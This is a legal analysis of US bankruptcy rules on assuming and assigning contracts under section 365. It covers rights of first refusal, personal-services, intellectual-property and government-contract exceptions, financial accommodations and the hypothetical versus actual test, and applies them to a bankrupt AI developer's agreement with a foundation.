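Courts have divided over rights of first refusal, which let the counterparty match a buyer's offer and take the asset itself. In the supermarket case of 1987, the lease gave the landlord 60 days to match any offer. The landlord argued that the clause decided only who would get the lease, and that the estate would receive the same price either way. Judge Yacos replied that there might be no offer to match, because a buyer has to investigate the business, disclose its own finances and perhaps fight over the lease in court, and it may not bother if the landlord can then take the lease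 at the same price. There was also no price to match, because the buyers had offered $250,000 for the whole supermarket without pricing the lease separately.

The North Carolina court upheld a right of first refusal in 2003. A convenience store chain's trustee wanted to sell the lease of one Georgia store to a bidder who had offered $250,000 for it as part of an all-or-nothing bid on several stores. The landlord had offered $301,000. It showed that it had accepted a low rent in return for the right, and that it owned the land around the store and wanted some control over what happened there. The court found that the right was part of the price of the lease. It added that a right to match the best offer doesn't restrict assignment at all, because the trustee can still sell to the highest bidder. The court saw no sign that the clause had put off buyers, but it relied on evidence that the bidder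 hadn't known about the clause, which is little guide to how a bidder who did know would act.

The size of the sale seems to affect whether courts enforce a right of first refusal. Judge Gerber (2007), in *In re Adelphia Communications Corp*, considered the sale of a cable company with about 2,500 local franchises, some of which gave the local authority such a right. He refused to enforce the rights that came only from contracts, though some that came from local laws survived under subsection (c). In the nursing home case, the buyer had bid more than $1 billion for a business with about 175 homes. The minority partner in one home wanted to match the part of the bid for that home, which it calculated as $4.5 million. The judge held that enforcing the right in this way would violate section 365(f), but other facts also counted against the partner. It had skipped two auctions where it could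 have bid for the home separately, and it would keep a separate yearly option to buy. However, McDonald Hopkins' *The impact of a right of first refusal clause* describes *IT Group* (2003), in which a Delaware court enforced a right to buy a share in a limited liability company because it saw the right as property under state law.

A right of first refusal therefore has a reasonable chance of being enforced when the estate is selling one asset and the counterparty can show what it gave up for the right. It has a poor chance when someone is buying the whole company, which is probably how a failed AI developer would be sold.

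Use restrictions differ because they apply from the first day of the contract, whether or not anyone transfers it, but they can still limit the number of possible buyers. In *U.L. Radio* (1982), which the North Carolina court cites, the lease allowed only a television shop, but the court let the estate assign it to someone who wanted to open a small bistro. According to Yacos, by 1987 most courts had claimed the power to relax such a clause if the landlord couldn't show that the change would cost it money.

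### A restriction on transfer or a term of the bargain

*Fleming* is the most useful case for distinguishing a restriction on transfer from an ordinary obligation. In 2002 the supermarket chain Albertson's transferred its Tulsa warehouse to Fleming, a grocery wholesaler, in a deal worth about $78 million. Fleming agreed to supply Albertson's stores in Oklahoma "from the Tulsa Facility". A nearly identical contract for stores in Nebraska did not specify a warehouse. Fleming went bankrupt within a year, and a rival wholesaler, AWG, wanted both contracts but not the Tulsa warehouse, which neither Albertson's nor Fleming had run profitably. Fleming gave up the warehouse on AWG's instructions.

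The bankruptcy court let AWG take over the Nebraska contract but not the Oklahoma one. AWG argued that it could deliver the same groceries at the same price from Oklahoma City, and that a term requiring every buyer to take on a loss-making warehouse was in effect a ban on transfer. The Third Circuit disagreed, reasoning that an assignment changes who performs an obligation, not the obligation itself. The court asked whether the term was integral to the deal and whether Albertson's needed it to get the full benefit of its bargain. The term met both tests, because the warehouse came with trained staff and an ordering system that Albertson's used to set prices and plan its marketing. "Some party" could also have performed the term, and AWG had made performance impossible by its own choice.

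The cases suggest that whether a term is enforceable depends first on when it takes effect. Courts usually refuse to enforce a term that applies only on transfer, such as a fee or a share of the profit, however much the counterparty paid for it. A term that bound the debtor all along usually binds the buyer too, unless the counterparty would lose nothing of substance without it. Rights of first refusal don't fit this pattern well, because courts sometimes enforce them even though they apply only on transfer.

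The loss doesn't have to be a loss of revenue. The Third Circuit rejected AWG's argument that only "economically material" terms counted. It cited *Southern Biotech* (1983), in which a blood plasma contract required the supplier to follow "good and sound medical practice" when collecting blood. The trustee could not give adequate assurance of that, so the court did not let him assume the contract. A duty to store weights under specified security, with regular inspections by the foundation, looks much more like that requirement than like a transfer fee. The foundation would do better to specify what any owner of the weights must do than to try to choose the owner. It would have to avoid duties that only the original developer could perform, because a court could see those as a ban on transfer.

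### Creditors and strangers

The main argument for free transfer is that it increases what creditors recover. Suppose a bankrupt developer has three years left on a contract for computing capacity at $10 million a year, and the market price has risen to $14 million. A buyer would pay up to $12 million for the contract, ignoring interest. If the data centre can veto the transfer, it can demand most of that sum for its consent, or refuse and lease the capacity to someone else at the higher price. If it can't, the creditors get the $12 million and the data centre still receives the $10 million a year it agreed to. Gerber describes this as Congress's choice: the value of a contract should go to the creditors, except in the fairly rare cases where the counterparty would suffer material harm beyond the loss of a windfall.

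It is fair to call the data centre's gain a "windfall", because it comes from a rise in the market. The word is less fair to Haggen's landlord, which had evidence that it accepted a lower rent for 22 years in exchange for a share of the profit. The creditors benefited from the low rent and also kept the landlord's half of the profit.

The other objection is that free transfer forces people to deal with strangers, or with someone worse. If AWG had won, Albertson's would have been buying groceries from the owner of competing supermarkets, some directly across the street. Warner Bros. lost a similar argument in November 2025 in *In re Village Roadshow Entertainment Group USA Inc.*, decided by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware. Village Roadshow had co-produced films with Warner Bros. since 1998 and owned rights to take part in sequels and other spin-offs. Its estate sold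 these rights for $18.5 million to Alcon, which was suing Warner Bros. separately. The judge held that the lawsuit would not affect Alcon's ability to perform. Warner Bros. said its partnership with Village Roadshow had rested on personal trust, but both partners had since changed owners and much of their staff.

This is a good answer to most companies that complain about having to deal with strangers. Anyone who signs a long contract with a corporation should expect to deal with different people by the end of it, even if nobody goes bankrupt, and so should the foundation over twenty years. But Warner Bros. could also protect itself by bidding for the rights, and its offer of $17.5 million came second. The foundation can't protect itself this way, because if it bought the developer's side of its own agreement, it would owe the $2 million a year to itself.

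## Contracts that the law does not allow to be transferred

Section 365(c)(1) is the main exception to the free transfer of contracts in bankruptcy. It lets a private club stop a bankrupt member's trustee from selling the membership, and it usually lets a patent owner stop a bankrupt company from selling its licence to use the patent, however much the buyer offers. It could also give the foundation the veto over buyers that its own no-transfer clause can't provide, but only if some law outside the Bankruptcy Code entitles the foundation to refuse them.

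### How the exception fits with the rule

Under section 365(c)(1), the trustee "may not assume or assign" a contract without the other party's consent if "applicable law" excuses that party from "accepting performance from or rendering performance to" anyone except the debtor or debtor in possession. "Applicable law" means law outside the Bankruptcy Code, such as a state's contract law or federal patent law. The other party can use this exception whether or not the contract restricts transfer.

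Section 365(c) is hard to reconcile with section 365(f), which lets the trustee assign a contract despite any "applicable law" that "prohibits, restricts, or conditions" the assignment. A law against transferring a contract seems to fall under both subsections. Subsection (f) makes an exception for (c), so (c) controls where they conflict. But if (c) preserved every law against assignment, the reference to "applicable law" in (f) would have no effect.

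The drafting history helps a little. In 1973 a commission set up by Congress proposed that a trustee should need the other side's consent to keep two kinds of contract: those with duties that the debtor could not lawfully delegate, and those under which the debtor employed someone. Svenhard's Swedish Bakery's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the Supreme Court to hear a 2025 case about the bakery's bankruptcy, quotes the commission as not wanting the law to force anyone to work for a bankrupt or to accept a bankrupt's personal services. The House of Representatives then passed a more general version that didn't mention personal services, and the final text is just as general. Congress therefore seems to have started from the idea that it can matter who performs a contract, then written a rule that covers more than employees and artists.

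The First Circuit read it this way in *Pioneer Ford Sales v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984). Pioneer, a bankrupt car dealer in Rhode Island, wanted to transfer its Ford franchise to a Toyota dealer. A Rhode Island statute required the manufacturer's consent but allowed it to refuse only on reasonable grounds. The lower court had approved the transfer because it thought that (c) protected only personal services. Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, saw no such limit in the text. He suggested that (f) overrides laws that enforce a no-transfer clause in the contract, while (c) preserves laws that forbid the transfer even when the contract is silent. Rhode Island's statute protected Ford regardless of the contract's terms, so Ford could refuse if it had reasonable grounds. Its refusal was reasonable because the Toyota dealer had been losing money and had much less working capital than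 Ford expected of its dealers.

A weakness of Breyer's solution is that nothing in (f) limits it to laws that enforce contract clauses. The Sixth Circuit reconciled (c) and (f) differently in *In re Magness* (1992). The trustee wanted to sell the full golf memberships of two bankrupt members of the Dayton Country Club in Ohio. These memberships were limited in number and had a waiting list. The court held that (f) overrides a law that bans assignment in general, while (c) preserves a law that more specifically excuses someone from dealing with a substitute. Ohio's law on private clubs fell under (c) because it let a club choose its own members. A sale would also have let the buyer skip the waiting list.

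Most courts now start from some version of the *Magness* reading, but its wording doesn't settle much, because any ban on assignment also excuses the counterparty from dealing with the new party. A lawyer can therefore usually describe the same law either way, so courts have looked at the reason for the law. In 2002 a Delaware bankruptcy court, ruling on the airport concessions of the car rental group ANC, held that (c) applies only if the law makes clear that the identity of the contracting party is crucial, or that public safety is at stake.

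Suppose a state taxes every transfer of a service contract and treats untaxed transfers as void. Subsection (f) would override that law because the tax has nothing to do with who performs the service. Now suppose another state lets patients refuse treatment from a surgeon who has bought their current surgeon's practice. Subsection (c) would preserve that law, which exists because patients care who operates on them.

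Under this reading, both subsections have some effect, but judges must decide why a legislature or an earlier court adopted a rule. The parties also can't create the exception by agreement. The foundation could write that the developer's identity is essential to the deal, and a court might treat that as evidence of what the parties wanted. But the foundation would still need a law that lets it refuse a substitute.

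### Personal services and relationships of trust

The rule that some duties are too personal to delegate comes from state contract law, most of which judges made. A customer chooses a portrait painter for skill and judgment that a substitute may not have, and courts can't easily measure the difference in money. The law similarly protects contracts that depend on personal trust, such as a client's agreement with a lawyer, because the client confided in a particular person.

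Warner Bros. claimed this protection in *Village Roadshow*, the 2025 case about rights to sequels and other spin-offs. A separate agreement covered each original film. When Warner Bros. decided to make a spin-off, it had to send Village Roadshow a notice with the script, the director, the confirmed cast and a proposed budget, and Village Roadshow had fifteen days to accept. If it accepted, it became a co-producer and owed a share of the cost. Warner Bros. paid the bills as they came in, and Village Roadshow paid its share with interest shortly before the film's distribution, often a year or two after the notice.

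California law governed the question. Judge Thomas Horan of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware explained that a personal-services contract must involve a personal relation of confidence or rely on a party's character and ability. It must also involve a special relationship or a unique skill, so that nobody else could do what the contract requires.

Horan considered what each side had to do, as well as the changes in ownership and staff since the two companies first worked together. Village Roadshow mainly had to pay. It could make suggestions about a film, but Warner Bros. was free to ignore them. Warner Bros.'s main duty was to offer Village Roadshow the chance to invest, and another company could take over either role. Horan also relied on California cases in which judges treated a contract with a corporation as evidence that it was not for personal services, because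 a corporation can act only through people whom it may later replace. He considered this evidence strong but not conclusive.

Another studio, Regency, had a better argument. Under its agreement with Village Roadshow, either company could start a spin-off and make it alone if the other declined, so Regency depended on its partner not to make a bad film that would reduce the value of their shared rights. The agreement also named people at each company who had to negotiate in a dispute. Horan was not persuaded. The agreement allowed successors to replace the people it named, and only one of the four still worked for his company, in a smaller role. Horan accepted that a buyer's films could affect the value of Regency's rights, but he treated the power to make a film alone as a right Village Roadshow had, not a service it owed Regency.

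This reasoning should worry any party that cares how the other side will use its powers. The personal-services rule, as Horan applied it, stops a substitute from taking over a duty that only the original party could perform, but it does much less to stop a stranger from using a right badly.

Warner Bros. appealed. The night before the sale hearing, it had bid $19.5 million, above Alcon's winning $18.5 million, but Horan had refused to reopen an auction that Warner Bros. agreed was fair. Bloomberg Law's *Warner Bros. Appeals 'Matrix' Studio's $18.5 Million Asset Sale* (2025) reported that Warner Bros. also asked to pause the sale during the appeal. Horan refused on 24 November (Sullivan, *Warner Bros. Can't Pause Village Roadshow Ch. 11 Sale*, 2025), and the federal district court in Delaware refused a month later.

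Those refusals matter because, under section 363(m) of the Code, a sale that closes without a stay remains valid even if the order approving it is later reversed, as Chapter11Cases' *Warner Bros. Seeks Emergency Stay to Block $18.5 Million Sale* explains. The sale in that case had to close by 31 December 2025, and Warner Bros. argued that if it closed without a stay, the company could win its appeal and still get no meaningful remedy. A counterparty that believes the law forbids a transfer therefore has to win at the sale hearing or persuade a judge to stop the closing.

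### Patent and copyright licences

Intellectual property law gives counterparties some of the protection that Regency lacked. It lets the owner of a patent or copyright refuse to extend a licence to a stranger, even if the licensee only has to pay or has no duties left. This fits the part of section 365(c)(1) about "rendering performance to" someone else, because the owner performs by letting the licensee use the invention or work.

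The rule for non-exclusive patent licences comes from federal judge-made law. The Ninth Circuit applied it in *Everex Systems v. Cadtrak* (1996), in which a bankrupt computer maker wanted to transfer its licence for a patented graphics technology to a buyer. The court held that the transfer required the patent owner's consent because the licence was personal to the licensee, even though the original deal was an ordinary commercial one between two companies.

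Suppose a patent owner has sold a licence to a small manufacturer for $100,000 and would charge a large manufacturer $5 million. The small manufacturer goes bankrupt. If its trustee could sell the licence, the large manufacturer might buy it for $2 million and never approach the owner. Every licensee could then compete with the owner in selling licences, and the owner could no longer choose who used the invention. The Ninth Circuit thought this would weaken the reward that patents offer inventors.

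The small manufacturer's creditors lose $2 million under this rule, and they might reasonably ask why a patent owner deserves more protection than Haggen's landlord, which lost its share of the profit on a lease. The best answer is that the small manufacturer never paid for a licence it could resell. If the owner had expected a resale, it would have charged more or insisted on limits. The landlord could make much the same argument about its low rent, but it still lost because its only protection was a clause in its contract. The patent owner is protected by a federal rule that applies even without such a clause.

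Bankruptcy courts treat non-exclusive copyright licences the same way, as a New York court did in *Patient Education Media* (1997). Most software licences are non-exclusive. The law on exclusive licences is less settled, because the Copyright Act counts them as transfers of ownership, and owners can normally sell what they own. In *Golden Books* (2001), a Delaware bankruptcy court held that an exclusive licensee could transfer its licence without consent. A year later the Ninth Circuit held the opposite in *Gardner v. Nike*, a dispute over a cartoon character that Nike had licensed to Sony.

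In *Village Roadshow*, Warner Bros. and Regency did not rely on these rules, probably because Village Roadshow co-owned the film rights rather than holding only a license.

The foundation's agreement includes a non-exclusive licence for the developer to use the foundation's evaluation software. If copyright law lets the foundation refuse a new licensee, section 365(c)(1) should protect that refusal, even though section 365(f) overrides the agreement's no-transfer clause. This protection comes from the software licence rather than from the promises the foundation most wants to preserve.

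### Trademark licences and franchises

A trademark licence lets one business sell goods or services under another's name. Customers rely on the name as a sign of consistent quality, and an owner who lets licensees use it without controlling quality can lose the trademark. For this reason, judge-made federal trademark law generally prevents licensees from transferring their licences without the owner's consent. In *In re XMH* (2011), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit described this as a default rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise.

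The best-known recent example is *Trump Entertainment Resorts* (2015). A company that ran casinos in Atlantic City had a licence to use Donald Trump's name and likeness. In 2014 the Trump company that owned the trademarks sued in New Jersey to end the licence, complaining that the casinos had fallen below the agreed standard. The casino company filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards, and the automatic stay halted the lawsuit. Judge Kevin Gross of the Delaware bankruptcy court let the lawsuit continue because the casino company could not have transferred the licence without consent. Under the hypothetical test that binds Delaware's bankruptcy courts, it therefore could not keep the licence either.

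A franchise usually includes a trademark licence and rules on how to run the business. Franchisors can therefore rely on trademark law to block a transfer, but many states have also passed statutes for particular industries, such as the Rhode Island law in *Pioneer Ford*. Car manufacturers invest in a dealer's reputation and depend on it for repairs and service, so they have reason to check who takes over. Dealers have often invested most of their money in one location and need to be able to sell. As a compromise, Rhode Island let manufacturers refuse only unsuitable buyers. Section 365(c)(1) preserves that right but doesn't enlarge it, so Ford would probably have had to accept the Toyota dealer if it had been well funded and profitable.

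### Government contracts

The federal Anti-Assignment Act forbids a company to transfer its contract with the federal government and allows the government to treat the contract as void if the company tries. Congress originally worried that influential people would buy up claims against the Treasury and press for payment. The statute also lets the government deal only with the company it selected after checking whether that company was honest and able to do the work.

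The Third Circuit applied it in *In re West Electronics* (1988). West made power supplies for missile launchers under a contract with the Air Force and wanted to finish the work itself after filing for Chapter 11. Because the Act excused the Air Force from accepting anyone else's performance, the court held that West could not keep the contract without the government's consent. Gross had to follow this ruling in the Trump case. A federal agency that bought services from a failing AI developer could use the same rule.

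In practice the government often consents. Under federal purchasing rules, an agency can sign an agreement recognising a new contractor that has acquired the assets needed to do the work. A buyer of the whole developer would have a good chance of getting such an agreement, but a buyer of the contract alone would not. The federal Act doesn't cover contracts with states and cities, which depend on state and local law. Those laws can also restrict transfers, as some local laws did in *Adelphia*, the cable company's bankruptcy.

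### Loans and financial accommodations

Under a separate exception in section 365(c)(2), a trustee may not assume or assign a contract to lend to the debtor, to "extend other debt financing or financial accommodations" to it, or to issue its securities. The counterparty doesn't need to rely on a law from outside bankruptcy to invoke this exception.

Suppose a bank agrees to lend a healthy AI developer up to $100 million, and the developer has borrowed $40 million when it files for bankruptcy. Without this exception, the trustee could demand the other $60 million on terms that the bank set when it expected repayment. The House report on an earlier version of section 365 already assumed that trustees could not do this, but lenders wanted the rule written into the statute. According to Svenhard's Swedish Bakery, a witness for the American Bankers Association told the Senate that it would be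 "preposterous" to make banks lend to a bankrupt borrower.

Congress did not define "financial accommodations", and almost any business contract involves some credit. A supplier that accepts payment after thirty days is in effect lending the price for a month. Courts have therefore tried to separate contracts whose purpose is finance from contracts that only include some credit. In *Thomas B. Hamilton* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit considered an agreement under which a bank processed card payments for a shop. If a customer disputed a purchase, the bank might have to return the money and then collect it from the bankrupt shop. The bank argued that this risk made the agreement a financial accommodation. The court disagreed, because the credit was incidental to a service. It added that a shop relying on card sales could hardly recover from bankruptcy if its bank was free to end the agreement.

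Warner Bros. made a similar argument in *Village Roadshow*. It paid for each film up front and waited a year or two for Village Roadshow's share, which looks a lot like a loan. Horan thought the agreements as a whole were not an accommodation, so he didn't decide whether this payment term was one. The agreements were mainly about the film rights and how the two companies would use them together. Village Roadshow helped pay for Warner Bros.' films in return for a share of the profits, so the financing ran mostly from the debtor to the counterparty. Section 365(c)(2) covers only help given to the debtor.

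Two months earlier, the Ninth Circuit had read the exception much more broadly in *In re Svenhard's Swedish Bakery* (2025). Svenhard's, a Californian bakery, had stopped paying into a union pension fund after closing its Oakland plant. Federal pension law requires an employer that leaves such a fund to pay towards the pensions it leaves behind. The fund put the bakery's share at about $50 million, which a statutory cap reduced to about $39 million. The bakery didn't have the money, so in 2019 the fund agreed to accept $3 million in 240 monthly payments of $12,500, plus separate instalments for about $500,000 of missed contributions. The fund reasoned that if it demanded the full amount, the bakery's secured creditors would seize its assets and leave the fund with little or nothing.

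The bakery closed a few months later, missed a payment and filed for Chapter 11. It then wanted to assume the settlement and assign it to United States Bakery, which had bought its business in 2014. This was part of a deal that the two bakeries and the committee of unsecured creditors had reached in mediation, without the pension fund. The fund would receive the reduced sum if the settlement survived, but otherwise it could try to collect the much larger original debt.

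The Ninth Circuit held that the settlement was a financial accommodation, so the bakery could neither keep nor transfer it. The court consulted dictionaries from around 1978, which defined an accommodation as a favour, usually but not always a loan. Accepting a small part of a debt because the debtor can't pay the rest fits that definition. The judges also reasoned that because Congress's list already included loans and debt financing, "financial accommodations" must cover something more. They compared the forgiven debt to an "extension of money" to the bakery.

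The court's decision may be consistent with *Village Roadshow*. The court accepted that an ordinary contract for goods or services can include incidental financial help without falling under the exception, but the settlement's only apparent purpose was to make the debt affordable. Horan would still have approved the film agreements under the court's approach. The two courts do define "accommodation" differently, since Horan repeated the usual formula that it means extending money or credit.

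In its request to the Supreme Court, the bakery argued that the exception exists to protect lenders from having to provide new money after a bankruptcy. The pension fund had already granted its discount and only had to receive payments. The bakery cited a statement by the bill's House sponsor, who said the words covered only an "extension of cash or a line of credit". It also claimed a conflict with the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Hamilton* and a 2004 Seventh Circuit ruling on United Airlines' card-payment contract.

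The argument about new money is strong, because the exception applies to a contract "to make" a loan or "extend" an accommodation, which most naturally describes something the counterparty has yet to do. But the bakery also needed to show that its settlement was executory, so it stressed that the fund still owed it a formal release from the original debts, due only after the last payment. If that release was important enough to make the contract executory, the fund had not yet finished extending its accommodation. A court could have decided against the bakery on this narrower ground. The conflict between the circuits is also weaker than the bakery suggested, because the card-payment cases concerned service contracts with some credit attached, and the Ninth Circuit would probably have decided them the same way.

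On 28 April, the Bakery and Confectionery Union and Industry International Pension Fund (2026) waived its right to respond to the request. Parties often waive when they expect the Supreme Court to reject a case, and the Court rarely takes a case without first asking for a response. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 18 May contained no decision on the request. The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds the bankruptcy courts of California and eight other western states unless the Supreme Court overturns it.

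*The Ninth Circuit's Expansive Reading of "Financial Accommodations"* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, predicts that creditors will use the ruling against many other agreements with companies in trouble, including promises to delay collecting a debt and waivers of loan conditions. This could make creditors more willing to grant discounts, because they may be able to escape them if the debtor goes bankrupt. It also makes such agreements less useful, because the debtor may lose the discount when it most needs it, and the other creditors then have to share the remaining assets with a much larger claim.

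The ruling could affect the foundation if the developer ran short of cash and asked for relief. Suppose the foundation agreed to cut the payments from $2 million a year to $200,000 to help the developer survive. If the two sides put this in a separate settlement, a California bankruptcy court might treat it as a financial accommodation. The developer then could not hold the foundation to the lower figure by assuming the settlement, and any insolvency clause in it would be enforceable, because section 365(e)(2) lifts the ban on such clauses for financial accommodations. If they instead amended the original agreement, the developer could argue that the discount was incidental to a contract about software and the storage of weights, and it would probably have the stronger argument.

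## Whether a debtor may keep a contract it could not transfer

Under section 365(c)(1), a trustee may not "assume or assign" a contract if the law lets the counterparty refuse to deal with anyone except the debtor. The counterparty can therefore block a sale of the contract. But many companies in Chapter 11 want to keep the contract and go on performing it, and federal courts have disagreed since 1988 about whether the counterparty can block that too.

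A software company may rely on dozens of patent and copyright licences that it cannot transfer without consent. If section 365(c)(1) also stops it from keeping them, a single licensor may be able to close the business, even if the company has paid every fee on time.

Under the *hypothetical test*, the court imagines the debtor transferring the contract to a stranger. If the law would let the counterparty refuse the stranger, the debtor can't keep the contract. Under the *actual test*, the debtor can keep the contract if it actually intends to perform it itself. In 2005 a New York bankruptcy judge proposed another reading, which reaches much the same result as the actual test but stays closer to the wording of the Code.

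### The hypothetical test

The Third Circuit created the hypothetical test in *In the Matter of West Electronics Inc* (1988), a case about power supplies for missile launchers. West, the manufacturer, argued that keeping the contract transferred nothing, because a company in Chapter 11 is so closely related to the same company before bankruptcy. Judge Greenberg replied that this missed the point, because the question was whether the Air Force could have refused a different defence contractor. The Anti-Assignment Act allowed it to, so West could not keep the contract.

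The argument has four premises:

1. The ban covers "assume or assign", and the word "or" means that it covers each act separately.
2. "Trustee" includes a debtor in possession, which has a trustee's powers and is subject to the same limits.
3. The condition in (c)(1) concerns what the law allows in general. It holds if the law excuses the counterparty from dealing with "an entity other than the debtor or the debtor in possession", even if nobody else wants the contract.
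4. The counterparty does not consent.

The debtor therefore can't assume the contract, whatever it plans to do with it. Greenberg also held that West had no legally recognisable interest in the contract, so the bankruptcy court should have lifted the automatic stay and let the Air Force terminate. Under this test, a counterparty can therefore leave the contract as well as object to the debtor's plans.

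Judge Higginbotham dissented on this point. He thought Congress had passed the Anti-Assignment Act to keep the government from ending up in a contract with a wholly separate company, and had not considered whether filing for bankruptcy makes a contractor a different party.

The Ninth Circuit adopted the hypothetical test eleven years later. Catapult Entertainment was building an online network for video game consoles and had licensed patents and other technology from Stephen Perlman. When it filed for Chapter 11 in October 1996, it had already agreed to a merger that would make it a subsidiary of Mpath. Its creditors and shareholders, who would receive about $14 million in cash, notes and securities, accepted the plan by the required majorities. Two lower courts let Catapult keep about 140 contracts and leases, including Perlman's licences.

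Perlman appealed and won in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Catapult Entertainment, Inc* (1999). Patent law excused Perlman from extending a non-exclusive licence to anyone but Catapult, and Perlman did not consent, so under the statute Catapult could not assume the licences. Catapult argued that Congress had never meant to stop debtors from keeping their own contracts, but the court considered itself bound by the statute's plain terms.

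In 2004 the Fourth Circuit took the same view of a software licence in *In re Sunterra Corp*. Judge King framed the dispute as one about the word "or". The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland had let Sunterra keep the licence. It conceded that the actual test has the weakness of reading "assume or assign" as "assume and assign", but thought the test fitted the goals of Chapter 11 better. The Fourth Circuit reversed. Singer explains in *Monopoly Meets Marketplace*, a January 2026 article for insolvency lawyers, that the court refused to turn "or" into "and" and rejected arguments based on the value of reorganisation.

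Sunterra's loss was unusually harsh because its licence was perpetual and royalty-free, and it had already paid in full, according to ABI's *First Government Contracts then Patents and Now Software*. Sunterra lost the licence because it filed for bankruptcy, even though the licensor, RCI, faced no new user. Sunterra called this result absurd, but the court disagreed.

Courts usually count the Eleventh Circuit as the fourth appeals court to accept the hypothetical test, because of its 1994 decision in *James Cable*. That decision is weaker support than the others. A New York court later pointed out that the Eleventh Circuit seems to have accepted the test without analysing it, and that the debtor won anyway because no law entitled the city of Jamestown to refuse a different cable company. Even so, a Georgia bankruptcy court held in 2015 that *James Cable* bound it to use the test.

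### The actual test

The First Circuit rejected the hypothetical test in 1995 and again in *Institut Pasteur* in 1997. It reasoned that section 365(c)(1) is meant to protect a counterparty from having to deal with a stranger. If a company in Chapter 11 keeps a contract and performs it, the counterparty is still dealing with the party it chose and does not need that protection. The court must therefore ask in each case whether the counterparty would actually have to deal with somebody else, and make sure that it receives the full benefit of its bargain.

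Most lower courts that are free to choose have followed the First Circuit, according to Jones Day's *Pennsylvania District Court Applies "Hypothetical Test" in Determining that Patent License Agreement*. Some openly read "or" as "and". Others rely on the Code's overall aims, and a few argue that the text requires the actual test.

The Fifth Circuit made the most careful textual argument in *Mirant*, though it was interpreting section 365(e)(2), the exception that lets some insolvency clauses take effect. That exception applies when "applicable law" excuses the counterparty from dealing with "the trustee" or "an assignee" and the counterparty doesn't consent.

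The energy company Mirant had sold the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, an option to buy electricity. Their agreement let Bonneville terminate and claim a payment if Mirant went bankrupt. Mirant filed for Chapter 11 in July 2003. Sixteen days later Bonneville terminated and claimed about $1.09 million as the cost of replacing the option. Both sides agreed that Bonneville would never have used the option, because electricity was cheaper on the market.

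Bonneville argued that its insolvency clause fell under the exception simply because the Anti-Assignment Act made the contract non-transferable. Judge DeMoss disagreed in *In the Matter of Mirant Corporation* (2006). He reasoned that a law is "applicable" only if it applies to something, and that it "excuses" a party only from some particular performance. Congress could have written an exception for every contract that the law makes non-transferable, but it had made the exception depend on the facts of each case. Mirant had transferred nothing, and Bonneville's lawyer had admitted in court that there was no assignee.

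DeMoss also held that the automatic stay requires even a counterparty whose insolvency clause falls under section 365(e)(2) to ask the bankruptcy court for permission before using it. Bonneville had not asked, so its termination notice violated the stay. But if the law does excuse the counterparty on the facts, the court must lift the stay and let it terminate.

*Mirant* is less helpful on section 365(c)(1) than its reasoning suggests. DeMoss warned that cases on one provision should carry only "informative weight" in interpreting the other, because their wording differs. He also left open whether a bankruptcy filing transfers a contract from the old company to the debtor in possession. In 1984 the Supreme Court had called it "sensible" to treat the two as the same entity, but only for the purposes of that case.

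### The *Footstar* reading

Footstar earned at least 95% of its revenue from running the shoe departments in more than 1,500 Kmart stores. After filing for Chapter 11 in 2004, it asked to keep its agreements with Kmart. It said it could then pay its creditors in full, but would probably have to liquidate if it lost the agreements. Kmart objected under section 365(c)(1), although it had kept the same agreements in its own bankruptcy less than a year before Footstar's filing.

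In *In re Footstar, Inc* (2005), Judge Hardin ruled for Footstar without reading "or" as "and". He began with the word "trustee". When a court appoints a trustee, a new person takes over the company's property and contracts. That person is an "entity other than the debtor or the debtor in possession", so the counterparty would have to deal with a stranger even if the trustee only kept the contract. It therefore makes sense that a trustee may neither assume nor assign the contract, and neither verb is redundant.

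Hardin then considered a company that still runs itself in Chapter 11, known as a debtor in possession. Section 1107 gives it a trustee's powers "subject to any limitations on a trustee", so he accepted that (c)(1) limits it in some way. He reasoned that the ban applies when the company transfers the contract, because the counterparty would then have to deal with a stranger, but not when the company keeps it, because nobody else is involved. Hardin called it "a virtual oxymoron" to stop a debtor in possession from keeping a contract in order to protect the counterparty from everyone *except* the debtor in possession.

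Hardin criticized how the appeals courts had treated the word "trustee". In *West Electronics*, Greenberg had quoted the section with a bracketed note that "trustee" includes the debtor in possession, citing section 1107. Hardin replied that section 1107 gives the debtor a trustee's powers but doesn't define "trustee" to include the debtor in possession.

The opening words of subsection (c), "The trustee may not assume or assign", also introduce the ban on keeping loan agreements, and Hardin accepted that this ban applies to debtors in possession. This makes it harder for him to rely on the word "trustee" alone. He answered that the conditions following those words differ. The loan condition depends on the type of contract, regardless of who keeps it, whereas the condition in (c)(1) refers to an entity other than the debtor. That is a fair answer, but it means that his result depends less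 on the word "trustee" than on whether (c)(1) refers to an actual third party or a hypothetical one, and the courts that use the hypothetical test disagree with him on that point.

*Footstar* still gives the counterparty some protection, even though the debtor won. If the court replaces the company's managers with a trustee because of fraud, or if the case moves to Chapter 7, the person in charge is an outsider who can't keep a non-transferable contract without the counterparty's consent. The foundation in our example would then gain a veto, even in a court that followed Hardin.

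### How well each reading fits the Code

The hypothetical test best fits the word "or" in "may not assume or assign". A museum sign saying that visitors may not eat or drink forbids eating even by people who don't plan to drink. Reading "or" as "and" would also make "assume" unnecessary, because section 365(f) requires a trustee to assume a contract before assigning it. If Congress had wanted to stop only transfers, it could have written "may not assign".

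But the argument about "or" shows only what the ban covers once its condition holds. The text is much less clear about when that condition holds. Judge Khorrami (2024), in *In re Welcome Group 2, LLC*, argued that it can never hold when a debtor keeps its own contract, because without a transfer there is no other entity for the law to excuse anyone from dealing with. This goes too far. One can correctly say that a lease excuses the tenant from paying rent after a fire even if there has been no fire. Similarly, one can say that patent law excuses Perlman from licensing strangers even if no stranger has asked. But DeMoss's reading of "applicable" is also natural, and the First Circuit thought that the words of section 365(e)(2) allowed either test.

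Both sides rely on the phrase "or the debtor in possession". Greenberg thought Congress had mentioned the debtor and the debtor in possession separately because it saw them as "materially distinct entities". In the *Adelphia* cable case, which Khorrami cites, Judge Gerber found the phrase hard to explain if a debtor in possession could never keep a non-transferable contract. Gerber's argument is more persuasive. Congress may well have regarded the two as distinct, but it grouped them together as parties the counterparty has no excuse to refuse.

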